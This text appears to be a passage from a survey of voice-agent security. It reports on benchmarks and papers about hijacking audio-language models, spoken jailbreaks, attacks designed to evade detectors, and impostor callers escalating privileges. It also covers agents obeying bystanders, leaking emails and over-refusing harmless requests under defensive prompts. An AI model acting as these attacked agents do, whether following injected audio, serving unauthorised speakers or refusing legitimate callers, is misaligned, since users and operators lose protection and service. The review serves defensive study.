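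Incident databases do not fill the gap either. *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes a demonstration by researchers. Yet its AI-generated text classifies the AudioHijack research as an "AI Incident" on the grounds of direct harm. Incident counts from such a source can therefore include research demonstrations, so it helps to read the entries before counting them.

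### Defences at the level of the signal

A microphone that does not respond to ultrasound prevents the problem. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted their ultrasonic commands well. Hardware improvements have not stopped such attacks completely, because Ling and colleagues succeeded with an iPhone 14 Pro as the recording device, using frequencies closer to the audible range. Manufacturers are less free to block those frequencies, since doing so would also remove sounds that some people hear.

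Hardware can interfere with detection. One kind of detector looks for leftover high-frequency energy that matches the speech in a recording. Ling and colleagues examined three devices and found that a Redmi phone kept this energy, while an iPhone and a stand-alone microphone filtered it out but still recorded the command.

Filtering and re-encoding slightly degrade the sound after it is recorded, in the hope that the system will still recognize ordinary speech but not an attack, which is often more fragile. When the 2016 researchers discarded a random 8% of the samples, the share of distorted commands transcribed correctly fell from about 42% to 27%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by only 1%. Discarding 20% reduced the share to 7%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14%, which few users would accept.

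Carlini and Wagner also found that a little random noise could undo their perturbations. They then made perturbations that survived the noise but were about 10 decibels louder, and others that survived MP3 compression but were about 15 decibels louder. A filter of this kind makes the attack harder to carry out and easier to hear, but not impossible.

Detectors tend to look best in their first test. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise ultrasonic commands, and it correctly sorted all 14 test recordings, seven of which were attacks. But a detector that misses a quarter of all attacks would still catch all seven about 13% of the time. The 2016 researchers, who had more data, found that their classifier caught 99.8% of distorted commands of the kind it had trained on, but only 69% of those made with full knowledge of the recogniser.

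Chen and colleagues tested several defences against their attack. Warning the model about injected instructions and giving it examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most aims. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. A service that processes 10,000 harmless recordings a day would therefore get 400 false alarms. Detectors that distort the audio and check whether the model's output changes did little better than guessing.

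One detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It is a classifier trained on the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the input as it generates an answer. The altered recordings shifted attention away from the user's request, and the classifier learned to detect that shift. It needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model cannot install it.

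### An attacker who knows about the defence

All these figures come from attacks that were not designed to evade the defence. A detector learns whatever trait distinguishes the attacks in its training set, but an attack may work without that trait, so an attacker who knows the trait can try to avoid it. When Chen and colleagues tried this against their attention detector, the share of attacks it caught fell from 93% to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

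Suppose an attack succeeds nine times in ten and the detector catches 93% of attempts. Roughly 6% of attempts then succeed unnoticed. If the attacker adapts, so that the attack succeeds eight times in ten and the detector catches 69% of attempts, about 25% succeed unnoticed. The detector is still worth having, but a buyer who saw only the first result would expect about a quarter as many unnoticed successes.

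Papers sometimes use "adaptive attack" to mean different things. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence that steers audio-language models towards refusal, uses the term for tests in which text jailbreaks were converted into speech. The stated purpose was to learn whether the jailbreaks still work when spoken, which differs from designing an attack around the defence. Feng and colleagues observe that current defences for audio-language models are largely adapted from methods for text and images, and recommend testing them against attackers who adapt the sound itself.

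If a voice agent asks for confirmation before an action and the right answer is always a spoken "yes", an attacker who expects the request can include the "yes" in the hidden audio. The 2016 researchers considered using spoken puzzles meant to be solvable only by people, but found that off-the-shelf speech recognition already transcribed more than half of one type perfectly and more than two-thirds of another.

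A tap on the user's screen or a private PIN is harder to supply through a microphone, although none of these studies measured how often either would stop an attack. Ordinary software should write the confirmation question from the tool call itself, because a hijacked voice model could misdescribe the action and get an honest "yes" to something the user never saw.

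## Whether safety training in text carries over to speech

A user can ask a voice agent for something harmful out loud, without hiding any sound in the audio. Whether the agent refuses depends largely on safety training done in text. Developers typically build an audio-language model by adding an audio encoder to a language model that already refuses dangerous written requests, as Peng, Liu and colleagues explain in *JALMBench* (2025). They hope the combined model will also refuse those requests when they are spoken.

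In a cascade, safety training in text largely carries over to speech by design, because the language model receives text either way and only a recognition error can change the request. An audio-language model works from sound, so the training carries over only if three conditions hold. The model must recognise the words. The spoken and written versions of a request must produce the same internal state, or at least states that share whatever triggers a refusal. The voice and sound quality must make no difference.

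### Two rates

Feng and colleagues define the two numbers that matter most in these tests. Take n harmful requests. Let x̃ᵢ be request number i after an attack has altered it, M(x̃ᵢ) the model's response, and E their evaluator (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Then

attack success rate = (1/n) Σᵢ E(x̃ᵢ, M(x̃ᵢ)).

With no attack, x̃ᵢ is just the original request. For m harmless requests, let R return 1 if the system's final response oⱼ refuses request xⱼ, and 0 if it does not. Then

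benign refusal rate = (1/m) Σⱼ R(xⱼ, oⱼ).

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0 and a benign refusal rate of 1, so a low attack success rate means little without the benign refusal rate. E is usually another language model. The benchmarks discussed here use different models as E, with different thresholds, so their percentages are hard to compare.

### The same requests in writing and aloud

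In a benchmark published at ICLR 2026, Peng and colleagues gave 12 models 246 harmful requests, each as both text and synthetic speech. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. Without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 17.0% of the time as text and 21.5% as speech.

Most of the average gap between speech and text comes from one of the 12 models, LLaMA-Omni, rather than from a mild weakness shared by audio-language models in general. Its rate rose from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in speech, which alone adds 4.1 points to the average. Across the other eleven models, the average gap is only about 0.4 points, with some worse in speech and others worse in text.

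*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AJailBench, a set of 1,495 jailbreak prompts in 118 synthetic voices and four English accents. The researchers tested seven models and concluded that those they could compare with text behaved very consistently in both forms. However, attacks succeeded less often in speech than in text on GPT-4o (19.0% against 31.7%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (54.8% against 67.2%) and Qwen2-Audio (55.2% against 64.8%), and more often on LLaMA-Omni (85.2% against 67.7%). The lower rates in speech may be partly due to how the prompts were chosen. The researchers kept only prompts that had already got past ChatGPT's safeguards in writing, which raises the text figures, most obviously for GPT-4o, also made by OpenAI.

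Most of these models date from 2023 to early 2025. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, with matched text and speech in English and Chinese. Without jailbreaks, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English ones in text and 92.1% in clean speech. Jailbreaks lowered refusal rates in both forms, more so in text, where the models tended to write longer, more detailed unsafe answers.

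So far the claim looks fairly good for well-trained models, but it fails on VoxSafeBench's test of whether a model protects secrets such as account numbers and passwords. Each request asks the model to repeat, format, check or save a secret that it is supposed to withhold. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret 23.9% of the time in text, 77.7% in clean speech, and 81.2% in speech with varied voices and backgrounds. Some of these disclosures may be harmless, since people who take phone orders often read a number back to confirm it. But text and speech were judged by the same standard, so whatever made the model cautious in text had much less effect in speech. A developer who has checked that an agent refuses spoken requests for weapons can't assume that it will follow its other rules in speech.

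### Recognising the words

A model that misunderstands a harmful spoken request will often look safe. Peng and colleagues found that two older models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave harmful answers more often in text than in speech, and attributed this to the models' poor understanding of audio. *RedVox* (2026), a benchmark in five languages, likewise treats a model's unrelated but safe replies to non-native speakers as a sign of poor understanding. If a developer gives such a model a better audio encoder, the attack success rate may rise even though the safety training has not changed.

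*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) tries to deal with this by reporting "comprehension-aware" rates of success and refusal for two open models. It also finds small differences in how toxic the answers are. Phi-4's answers tended to be more toxic when the request was spoken, and Qwen2's when it was written.

Other researchers screen their recordings. Feng and colleagues regenerated a recording if Whisper made too many mistakes in transcribing it. For VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, but between 1.4% and 5.3% for the Chinese varieties. Screening makes sense in a test of safety training, because a model's failure to understand a garbled recording could otherwise be counted as a refusal.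 But recognition works well in these tests partly because the researchers removed the speech on which it might have failed. The model under test also has its own encoder, so it may still fail to understand a recording that Whisper transcribes accurately.

A model can recognise sensitive information in speech and still respond wrongly. Gemini 3 Flash correctly recognised private credentials in 98.0% of VoxSafeBench's clean English recordings but disclosed them in 88.8% of the matching requests, so mishearing cannot explain the disclosures in this case.

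### Reaching the same internal state

To try to explain the gaps, Peng and colleagues recorded the final-layer vectors of three models while each processed harmless, harmful and jailbreak requests, both written and spoken. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that turns vectors of thousands of numbers into points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together.

In LLaMA-Omni, the written requests formed separate groups by intent, but the spoken ones fell into a single cluster. This fits the rise in the model's success rate from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in speech, because a model that does not separate harmful from harmless speech has little basis for refusing one and answering the other. Qwen2-Audio kept the spoken groups apart, and its success rates were almost equal, at 6.9% in text and 7.3% in speech. Because the two models have similar kinds of encoder, encoder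 type alone doesn't explain the difference.

The third model, GLM-4-Voice, converts each 0.08 seconds of sound into a token from a fixed set, much as a text model divides writing into tokens. Written and spoken requests to the model overlapped on the map. Peng and colleagues conclude that this design, trained on mixed sequences of speech and text, is the most promising way to carry safety over from text to speech, and cite success rates of 18.7% in text and 19.5% in speech.

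The evidence for that recommendation is weak. A table in the same paper comparing different voices lists GLM-4-Voice's spoken rate as 26.4% for the same recordings, and its rate is at least 24.8% for every other set of voices in the table. If 26.4% is right, the gap is nearly eight points, and the 12-model average for speech is 22.1% instead of 21.5%. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM also turn speech into tokens, and their spoken and written results differ noticeably.

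*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared edited speech with the original recordings, again using t-SNE. In all three models examined, the encoder's vectors grouped mainly by the kind of edit, such as faster speech or background noise, rather than by what the speaker said. In Qwen2-Audio, the grouping followed meaning by the eighth layer of the language model, and by layer 31 the edited and original versions had nearly merged. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, they merged only partly. In SALMONN-7B, the edits still formed separate clusters at layer 31, and they disturbed this model's refusals more than those of the other two.

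The premise is therefore false if taken literally, because even a robust model starts with different internal states for different versions of a request. It may be enough for these differences to disappear before the layers that determine whether the model refuses. The maps are consistent with this weaker version, but they cover only a few models, and t-SNE can exaggerate or hide the distance between groups. To show that the merging causes the refusals, researchers would have to change the vectors and observe the effect, as some defences that act on internal vectors attempt to do.

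### Voice, accent and sound quality

On average, the speaker's voice made little difference in JALMBench. Peng and colleagues tried male and female voices, British, Indian and Australian accents, three other speech synthesisers, and recordings by six people. The average success rate across the 12 models stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%.

Some models shifted much more than the average. A British accent cut SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1%, while all three accents raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to around 40%. Qwen2-Audio went from 7.3% with the default voice to 15.4% with either a male or a female one. Such shifts cancel out in the 12-model average, so it is little comfort to a developer who runs one model. *RedVox* is somewhat more reassuring about non-native speakers. In contrast to earlier work with synthetic accents, it found negligible or statistically insignificant bias in five of eight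 models.

In JALMBench, changing the language had a much bigger effect than changing the voice. It generally made harmful answers less common, which Peng and colleagues tentatively attribute to limited training data in languages other than English. Mixing languages within a request may have the opposite effect. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), the average success rate for spoken requests rose from 16.39% in a single language to 17.01% when English was mixed with another. The increase was statistically reliable but far smaller than the differences between models. Mistral's Voxtral, for example, complied with 46.80% of the requests in a single language.

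Changes in sound quality greatly affect how often some models give harmful answers, but hardly affect others. Cheng and colleagues recorded 4,700 harmful questions, 2,497 explicit and the rest more indirect, and made 20 edited versions of each recording. They tested nine models and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was longer than 50 words and Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, classified it as harmful. On explicit questions, background noise raised the success rate against SALMONN-13B from 31.3% to as much as 59.9%. Nearly every edit lowered the rate for Qwen2-Audio. The rate for GPT-4o-Audio, which they tested on a smaller set to save money, never rose by more than 1.7 points.

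Song and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, conclude more strongly that small changes which preserve the meaning significantly reduce the safety of leading models. In the 2025 preprint, such changes raised GPT-4o's attack success rate from 23.5% to 31.4%, Gemini's from 61.1% to 73.7%, and three other models' rates by 3.5 to 9.4 points. But this rate counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is confused or evasive. A separate judge looked for actual policy violations and found fewer after the changes in all five models. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 35.0% to 24.9%. The answers also became less relevant to the questions. The evidence is mixed, since the toxicity score rose slightly for four of the five models, but much of the apparent loss of safety may come from models understanding the questions less well.

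The right response to a request can also depend on the speaker's voice. An adult who asks how to use a power drill should get instructions, while a child should be told that an adult needs to help. Text training does little to prepare a model for this, because a written request has no voice. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro directly whether a speaker was a child, it was right 83.1% of the time. When a child asked for help, the model took the speaker's age into account in only 39.5% of its answers, even with a general reminder that the sound might be relevant. Adding a written note that the speaker was a child raised this to 85.0%. The model could usually recognize a child's voice and adjust its answer for a child, but it often failed to adjust when the sound was the only cue.

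### Ten open models under the same conditions

Studies of audio jailbreaks differ in models, requests and judges, so in May 2026 Feng and colleagues compared several attacks and defences under the same conditions. They classify attacks as changing what the speaker says, how the voice says it, the waveform, or the model's internal vectors, and their experiment covers the first three. They used a speech synthesiser to read 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, an existing text benchmark, to ten open models. The models received only audio, so the study measures how well refusals hold up in speech but not whether they would have done better in text.

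An OpenAI guard model served as the judge, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over the ten models, and the benign refusal rate with no attack.

| Defence | No attack | Spoken override instructions | Fictional framing | Dilution with harmless material | Any of 20 voice and language variants | Any of 20 signal edits | Harmless requests refused |
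|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.071 | 0.176 | 0.376 | 0.165 | 0.458 | 0.223 | 0.171 |
| VoiceShield | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.441 | 0.189 | 0.307 |
| Defensive prompt | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.461 |

With no attack and no defence, about 7% of harmful requests got an unsafe answer. The strongest rewording, which places the request in a fictional setting, raised this to nearly 38%. The highest rate, 45.8%, came from trying 20 versions of each request in different voices and languages and counting a success if any of them worked.

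With no attack, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni gave no unsafe answers, while Audio Flamingo 3 gave 22 in 100. A model that fails 3% of the time would still answer 100 requests safely in about one test out of 20, so a model that scored zero may still fail occasionally. MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers across the attacks, but it also refused 56% of the harmless requests, so its refusals were fairly indiscriminate.

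### What 20 tries do to a percentage

The figure of 0.458 is easy to misread as the danger of an unusual voice. Suppose every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If tries were independent, an attacker with no special skill who made 20 tries at the no-attack rate of 0.071 would succeed about three-quarters of the time (1 − 0.929²⁰ ≈ 0.77). The observed figure is much lower, which suggests that failures cluster on certain requests and models. If a model nearly always answers one request and nearly always refuses another, more tries add little.

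Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test with 262 requests and 32 edited versions of each, and the results show the same pattern.

| Test | Success in one try | Tries | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, ten open models | 7.1% | 20 | 77% | 45.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio | 13.3% | 32 | 99% | 48.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues, SALMONN-7B | 31.6% | 32 | almost 100% | 85.1% |
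| Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 32 | 20% | 8.4% |

Differences between models account for much of the shortfall in the first row. Applying the formula to each of the ten models separately and averaging the results gives about 0.51 instead of 0.77. That is close to 0.458 partly by luck, because the formula's errors for individual models offset each other. For Audio Flamingo 3, it predicts success on 99 requests in 100, but the observed figure was 55, so the model's failures to refuse must cluster on particular requests. The error for Fun-Audio-Chat was in the opposite direction, with no failures on the plain recordings but 44 in 100 with the variants. Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump, so the changes of voice or language probably did weaken this model's refusals.

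It is hard to say which of the two was responsible. Feng and colleagues describe these variants as acoustic, but 1,717 of the 2,000 recordings were translations into languages other than English. We also can't conclude from the 0.458 that a typical variant is more dangerous than the plain recording. If only one of the 20 variants worked in each successful case, the average success rate per recording would be 0.458 ÷ 20, or about 0.023, below the 0.071 for plain speech. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 20 tries. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe would report at least one success in about 18% of cases, even if every answer was safe.

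Success rates from one try should therefore not be compared directly with success rates from many. Fictional framing reached 0.376 with a single rewording of each request, so the experiment does not show that changing the voice is the stronger attack. The same caution applies to JALMBench. It gave plain spoken requests one try each, but allowed up to 40 for persuasive rewording, which had a success rate of 90.4%, and up to 600 for one type of audio editing.

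The many-try figure is still useful, because a determined user can keep trying. Repeated attempts take longer, though. In Feng and colleagues' set-up, 20 variants took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for fictional framing and 3 seconds for a plain request. Repetition also leaves near-identical requests in the logs.

### What the defences cost

VoiceShield is a guard model built on Whisper that checks speech before it reaches the main model. It almost eliminated successful attacks that used spoken override instructions and more than halved those that used fictional framing. It had little effect on requests diluted with harmless material, and almost none on the voice and language variants. It also raised the share of harmless requests that were refused from 0.171 to 0.307. It takes only about 0.14 seconds per request, which matters because people notice pauses in conversation.

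The defensive prompt is a written instruction to refuse operational help with harmful acts. It cut the rate for the voice and language variants from 0.458 to 0.098, but the models then refused 0.461 of the harmless requests, even though the prompt told them to answer harmless questions on sensitive topics as normal.

For plain requests, the prompt prevented about 7 unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests and caused 29 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. VoiceShield prevented about 3 unsafe answers and caused 14 more refusals. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench often touch on sensitive subjects, such as a short story about a character who uses heroin, so a shop's phone line would not turn away nearly half its callers. A health or crisis line gets many calls about such subjects, and refusing them could do serious harm.

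Averages are again a poor guide to how a particular product will behave. The prompt raised Voxtral-Small's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 51%, and diluted requests succeeded more often with it than without it (0.50 compared with 0.39). For MiDashengLM, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%, while the attack success rate averaged over all the tests fell from 0.320 to 0.107. The prompt therefore seems worth using with MiDashengLM but not with Voxtral-Small.

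Checking the answer may work better than checking the request, because a harmful answer is harmful however the user asked for it. In JALMBench, applying Llama Guard to the text of the answers cut the success rate of plain spoken harmful requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. The average rate across plain requests and eight kinds of attack fell from 53.7% to 35.7%. Peng and colleagues report almost no loss of usefulness, but they measured this with 455 general-knowledge questions, which a safety filter is unlikely to block, so we can infer little about how many harmless questions on sensitive subjects it would block. The test also leaves out harm in the sound itself, which AudioGuard checks separately from the words.

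### From synthetic recordings to live calls

Feng and colleagues present their results as evidence of weaknesses under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often attacks succeed in the real world. They used only synthetic speech, without the hesitations, microphones and background noise of real calls. They tested open models but no commercial systems, live voice assistants or full-duplex agents. Each test consisted of a single request, although a real caller can build up to a harmful one over several turns.

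Using synthetic voices may be the least serious of these problems. In JALMBench, human recordings gave an average success rate of 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the default synthetic voice in the same table. In VoxSafeBench, replacing synthetic speech with recordings by three adults changed the average results on four safety and privacy tasks by at most 3.2 points. All of these people were reading from scripts, however, so the comparisons show that a good synthesiser can replace recordings of careful reading, but not how a model responds to an upset caller on a poor connection.

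The lack of live products is harder to make up for. In JALMBench, the two commercial models did much better than most open ones on plain spoken requests, with attack success rates of 3.3% for GPT-4o-Audio and 5.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now old, and OpenAI deprecated GPT-4o-Audio before VoxSafeBench's follow-up tests were complete. A finished product also has checks around the model that can block a bad answer, and tools that can turn one into an action. The main published evidence on how GPT-Live handles spoken requests comes from OpenAI's own tests.

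## Whose voice the agent should obey

Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse. An agent that controls accounts and doors also has to decide whether the speech it picks up is an instruction or only content to process and, if it is an instruction, whether the speaker is allowed to give it.

### Instructions, material and permission

If a cardholder tells the bank's agent, "Raise my credit limit to ten thousand dollars", that is an instruction. If the same sentence is in a voicemail that the agent is summarising for a clerk, it is only content to report. If the cardholder's teenage son says it to the agent, it is an instruction he has no right to give.

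Agents that work only in text make both kinds of mistake. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose private data without any action by the user. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests and disclosed 124 email records, refusing only what looked overtly suspicious. They judged whether a request looked harmful when they should have checked who was making it, a mistake that better speech perception would not have prevented.

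Sound adds more uncertainty. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, treat an action as correct only if the speech was meant for the agent, the speaker had the authority to ask, and the agent got the words right. Call the probabilities of these α, σ and γ. The probability p that all three hold can't be higher than the lowest of them, and if they are independent given the audio,

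p = α × σ × γ.

An agent that is 95% sure of each is only about 86% sure that it should act. A speech recogniser's confidence score covers only γ. In practice, Latif and colleagues estimate σ from how closely the voice matches an enrolled user, and they acknowledge that a match does not establish what the user is allowed to do. The son, for example, may well be an enrolled user of the family's smart speaker.

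### One microphone for everyone

A typed message usually reaches an agent through a logged-in account. Sound from a room isn't tied to an account, so the agent has to work out from the voice whether it is hearing the owner, a guest, a television or a cloned voice. Automatic speaker verification does worse on short utterances and overlapping speech, both common when people give commands in a busy kitchen. Wang and colleagues list defences against copied voices, such as marks in synthetic speech and tests for a live speaker. These make a copy less likely to pass as the owner. Filtering out background speech does not check who is speaking.

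Current models make little use of the evidence they have about who is speaking. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, began each test with speech from the wearer of a device. Then either the wearer, close by, or a bystander, further away, gave a command, which was worded identically in both cases. None of the six models tested without extra training stayed silent for more than 14% of the bystander's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the wearer's commands but ignored only 1% of the bystander's.

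Targeted training changed this. A version of Qwen3-Omni trained on such pairs ignored 91.3% of the bystander's commands and still chose the right tool for every nearby command from the wearer. However, it also ignored 60% of commands in the wearer's own voice when they sounded distant. The benchmark counts this as correct because its rules require the speaker to be near, but it shows that the model had partly learned to obey whoever is close. That is reasonable for smart glasses, but it would not protect a phone's owner from a thief who is holding the phone.

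Knowing who spoke is sometimes not enough either. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses short staged conversations in which one person asks for an action that another controls. GPT Realtime 2.1 handled up to 86.5% of the English cases correctly, and Qwen3-Omni, the best open model, handled 63.5%. In some cases the person in charge had said nothing either way, so the agent should have waited. Open models went ahead in 28.6% of these cases, treating silence as consent. They still did so in 33.3% when given a transcript that named each speaker instead of the audio.

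### Five models and injected audio

Hou and colleagues tested how models distinguish instructions from material in a study presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The user supplies a recording and usually a typed question. An attacker has added one of four things to the recording, which are everyday sounds that interfere with it, a competing spoken instruction, biased remarks about men or women, or a false standard for a model that is grading emotion or audio quality.

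For interference and competing instructions, the measure is the share of attacks that fail. For biased remarks, raters score the answers for harmlessness and consistency from 0 to 1, and the robustness score is

1 / (1 + |s̄_b − s̄_i| + |σ_b − σ_i|),

where s̄ is the average rating, σ is the spread of the ratings, and b and i stand for answers before and after injection. A model that is equally biased in both conditions gets a perfect 1, because the formula measures change. It also cannot go much below 0.45, so the lowest score in the table, 0.43, is about as bad as this measure can show.

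For grading, the score is roughly 1 minus the share of the gap between the grades of bad and good recordings that the injection closes. If a model normally gives bad recordings a 1 and good ones a 5, and the injection raises the bad ones to 2, the model scores about 0.75. The table shows results without any defence.

| Scenario | GPT-4o-audio | Qwen-omni-turbo | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN-7B | Phi-4-multimodal |
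|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 26% | 32% | 10% | 64% | 19% |
| Competing instruction | 3% | 92% | 10% | 48% | 94% |
| Biased remarks | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Grading emotion | – | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Grading audio quality | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Biased remarks had almost no effect on GPT-4o-audio, but it nearly always followed the competing instruction. The row for everyday sounds is weak evidence about obedience. For example, one question asked where a conversation was probably taking place, and the added sound was a flushing toilet, so "bathroom" is a sensible answer. The rankings of individual models are also somewhat uncertain, because Phi-4 is the most robust at grading emotion according to the paper's text but last in its table.

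Hou and colleagues report that models that are better at following instructions tend to resist injection less, and that safety-aligned models resist it more. The first pattern makes sense because a model that often ignores its user will also ignore an attacker. But with only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so this is still a hypothesis to test on more models. A written warning in the system prompt raised resistance to competing instructions from 48% to 75% for SALMONN but only from 3% to 5% for GPT-4o-audio, so developers can't assume that telling a model whom to obey will work.

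### Aegis: simulated callers and simulated agents

Hou and colleagues' models only answered questions. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, built voice agents that could act, for a bank's call centre, a company's IT support desk and a logistics dispatcher. Each agent first checks the caller's identity and then provides services such as transfers, password resets or changes of delivery address. An automated attacker based on GPT-4o pursued one of five kinds of misuse:

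- authentication bypass, or getting service without passing the identity check;
- privacy leakage, or extracting sensitive information;
- privilege escalation, or getting more authority than the caller has;
- data poisoning, or planting false records or instructions that the agent later relies on;
- resource abuse, or using the agent for unrelated work.

The attacker played five characters and made ten attempts at each kind of misuse as each character, for a total of 250 conversations with each of seven models. Each attempt lasted at most ten turns. GPT-4o also judged from the transcripts whether each attack had succeeded.

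The researchers ran every experiment twice, once letting the agent read the customer database directly and once limiting it to sending queries through an intermediate layer and receiving the results. The table gives success rates in percent, with direct access before the arrow and query-only access after it.

| Model | Authentication bypass | Privacy leakage | Privilege escalation | Data poisoning | Resource abuse |
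|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 → 0 | 16.8 → 0 | 9.5 → 4.4 | 4.8 → 8.4 | 62.6 → 58.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6 → 0 | 18.4 → 0 | 10.6 → 8.4 | 8.4 → 10.8 | 67.4 → 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2 → 0 | 21.2 → 0 | 14.4 → 10.2 | 11.2 → 12.4 | 57.8 → 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 → 0 | 13.6 → 0 | 8.4 → 6.0 | 6.2 → 9.2 | 43.4 → 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 → 0 | 15.2 → 0 | 6.4 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 7.2 | 36.8 → 48.0 |
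| Qwen2-Audio | 18.0 → 0 | 27.8 → 0 | 27.8 → 14.8 | 18.8 → 15.2 | 71.8 → 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.4 → 0 | 20.8 → 0 | 24.4 → 12.4 | 17.6 → 13.2 | 54.4 → 44.8 |

The study's main finding is that query-only access removed authentication bypass and privacy leakage for all seven models. This is plausible because a model that never sees the stored security answer can't read it out or accept a near miss. With no successes in fifty attempts, any one model could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, but chance is unlikely to explain zero successes across all seven.

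The zeros do not include impostors who know the right answers. The judge counted a bypass only if the agent gave service without valid authentication, and these impostors would pass the check. In the other four categories, the attacker had valid credentials from the start.

Privilege escalation fell from 14.5% to 8.5% on average. Data poisoning hardly changed overall but rose for five of the seven models. Resource abuse stayed above 50% on average, but it is the mildest category, since it includes agents telling a joke or helping with homework.

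Li and colleagues conclude that access restrictions alone cannot stop these behavioural attacks. Their experiment supports this for restrictions on reading data, but it did not test strict limits on actions. The bank's tool for raising credit limits could approve requests automatically in test mode, and the agent's instructions told it never to refuse help or send a customer elsewhere. Some of the remaining escalation may therefore have occurred because the software left the decision to a model instructed to be helpful. Real deployments could do better or worse than these percentages, and all seven models are now old.

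The automated attacker may also have been too weak. When three people made the calls and the agent had access to the database, they bypassed authentication more often against every model, between 13.6% and 22.0% of the time. The trial was small, but it suggests that people are better than the automated attacker at getting past an identity check. The attacker's character and the apparent gender of its voice made little difference.

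### A caller who wants a higher limit

Suppose someone phones a bank, says she is Ms Ortega, and asks the voice agent to raise her credit limit from $2,000 to $10,000. The agent assigns a 95% probability to each of α, σ and γ, so p is about 0.86.

Latif and colleagues derive a rule for whether to act or ask. Let G be the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one and κ the effort of answering a question. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. Asking is worth G − κ, if the answer settles the matter. Acting is therefore at least as good when

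p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C).

With the paper's illustrative values of G = 1 and κ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.85 for a minor mistake (C = 1) and 0.97 for a serious one (C = 10). The agent's confidence is just high enough to carry out a trivial request for this caller, but too low to raise her limit.

So it asks, "Do you want a new limit of ten thousand dollars?", and she says yes. The agent can now be practically certain that she was talking to it and that it heard the amount correctly. But p now equals σ, which is still 0.95, below 0.97. The rule assumes that a question removes all the uncertainty, but an answer in the same voice cannot establish whose voice it is.

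Even perfect proof that the caller is Ms Ortega would entitle her only to ask for a higher limit, since the bank decides whether to grant it. If the agent approves an increase beyond the bank's rules because she sounds desperate or says that a manager has agreed, it has let a genuine customer escalate her privileges, and no analysis of her voice could have prevented that.

### Safeguards outside the model

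The bank can start with permissions. If the agent's tool can only file an application, and the credit system or a member of staff decides, a caller can't raise the limit by persuading the agent. Qi and colleagues call the general principle least privilege: each tool gets only the access its task requires. Permissions don't prevent misuse of the access they allow, such as filing an application in someone else's name, and they depend on the software having identified the caller correctly.

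*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can get that identity wrong. Simulated groups of two to seven people shared one agent, and the software checked each tool call against the permissions of whoever the agent named as the requester. The four commercial agents made at least one unauthorised or misattributed call in 22% to 72% of sessions with tools. In a restaurant scenario, Gemini 3.8 Live twice looked up a booking for a guest who wasn't allowed to see it, after naming an authorised guest as the requester.

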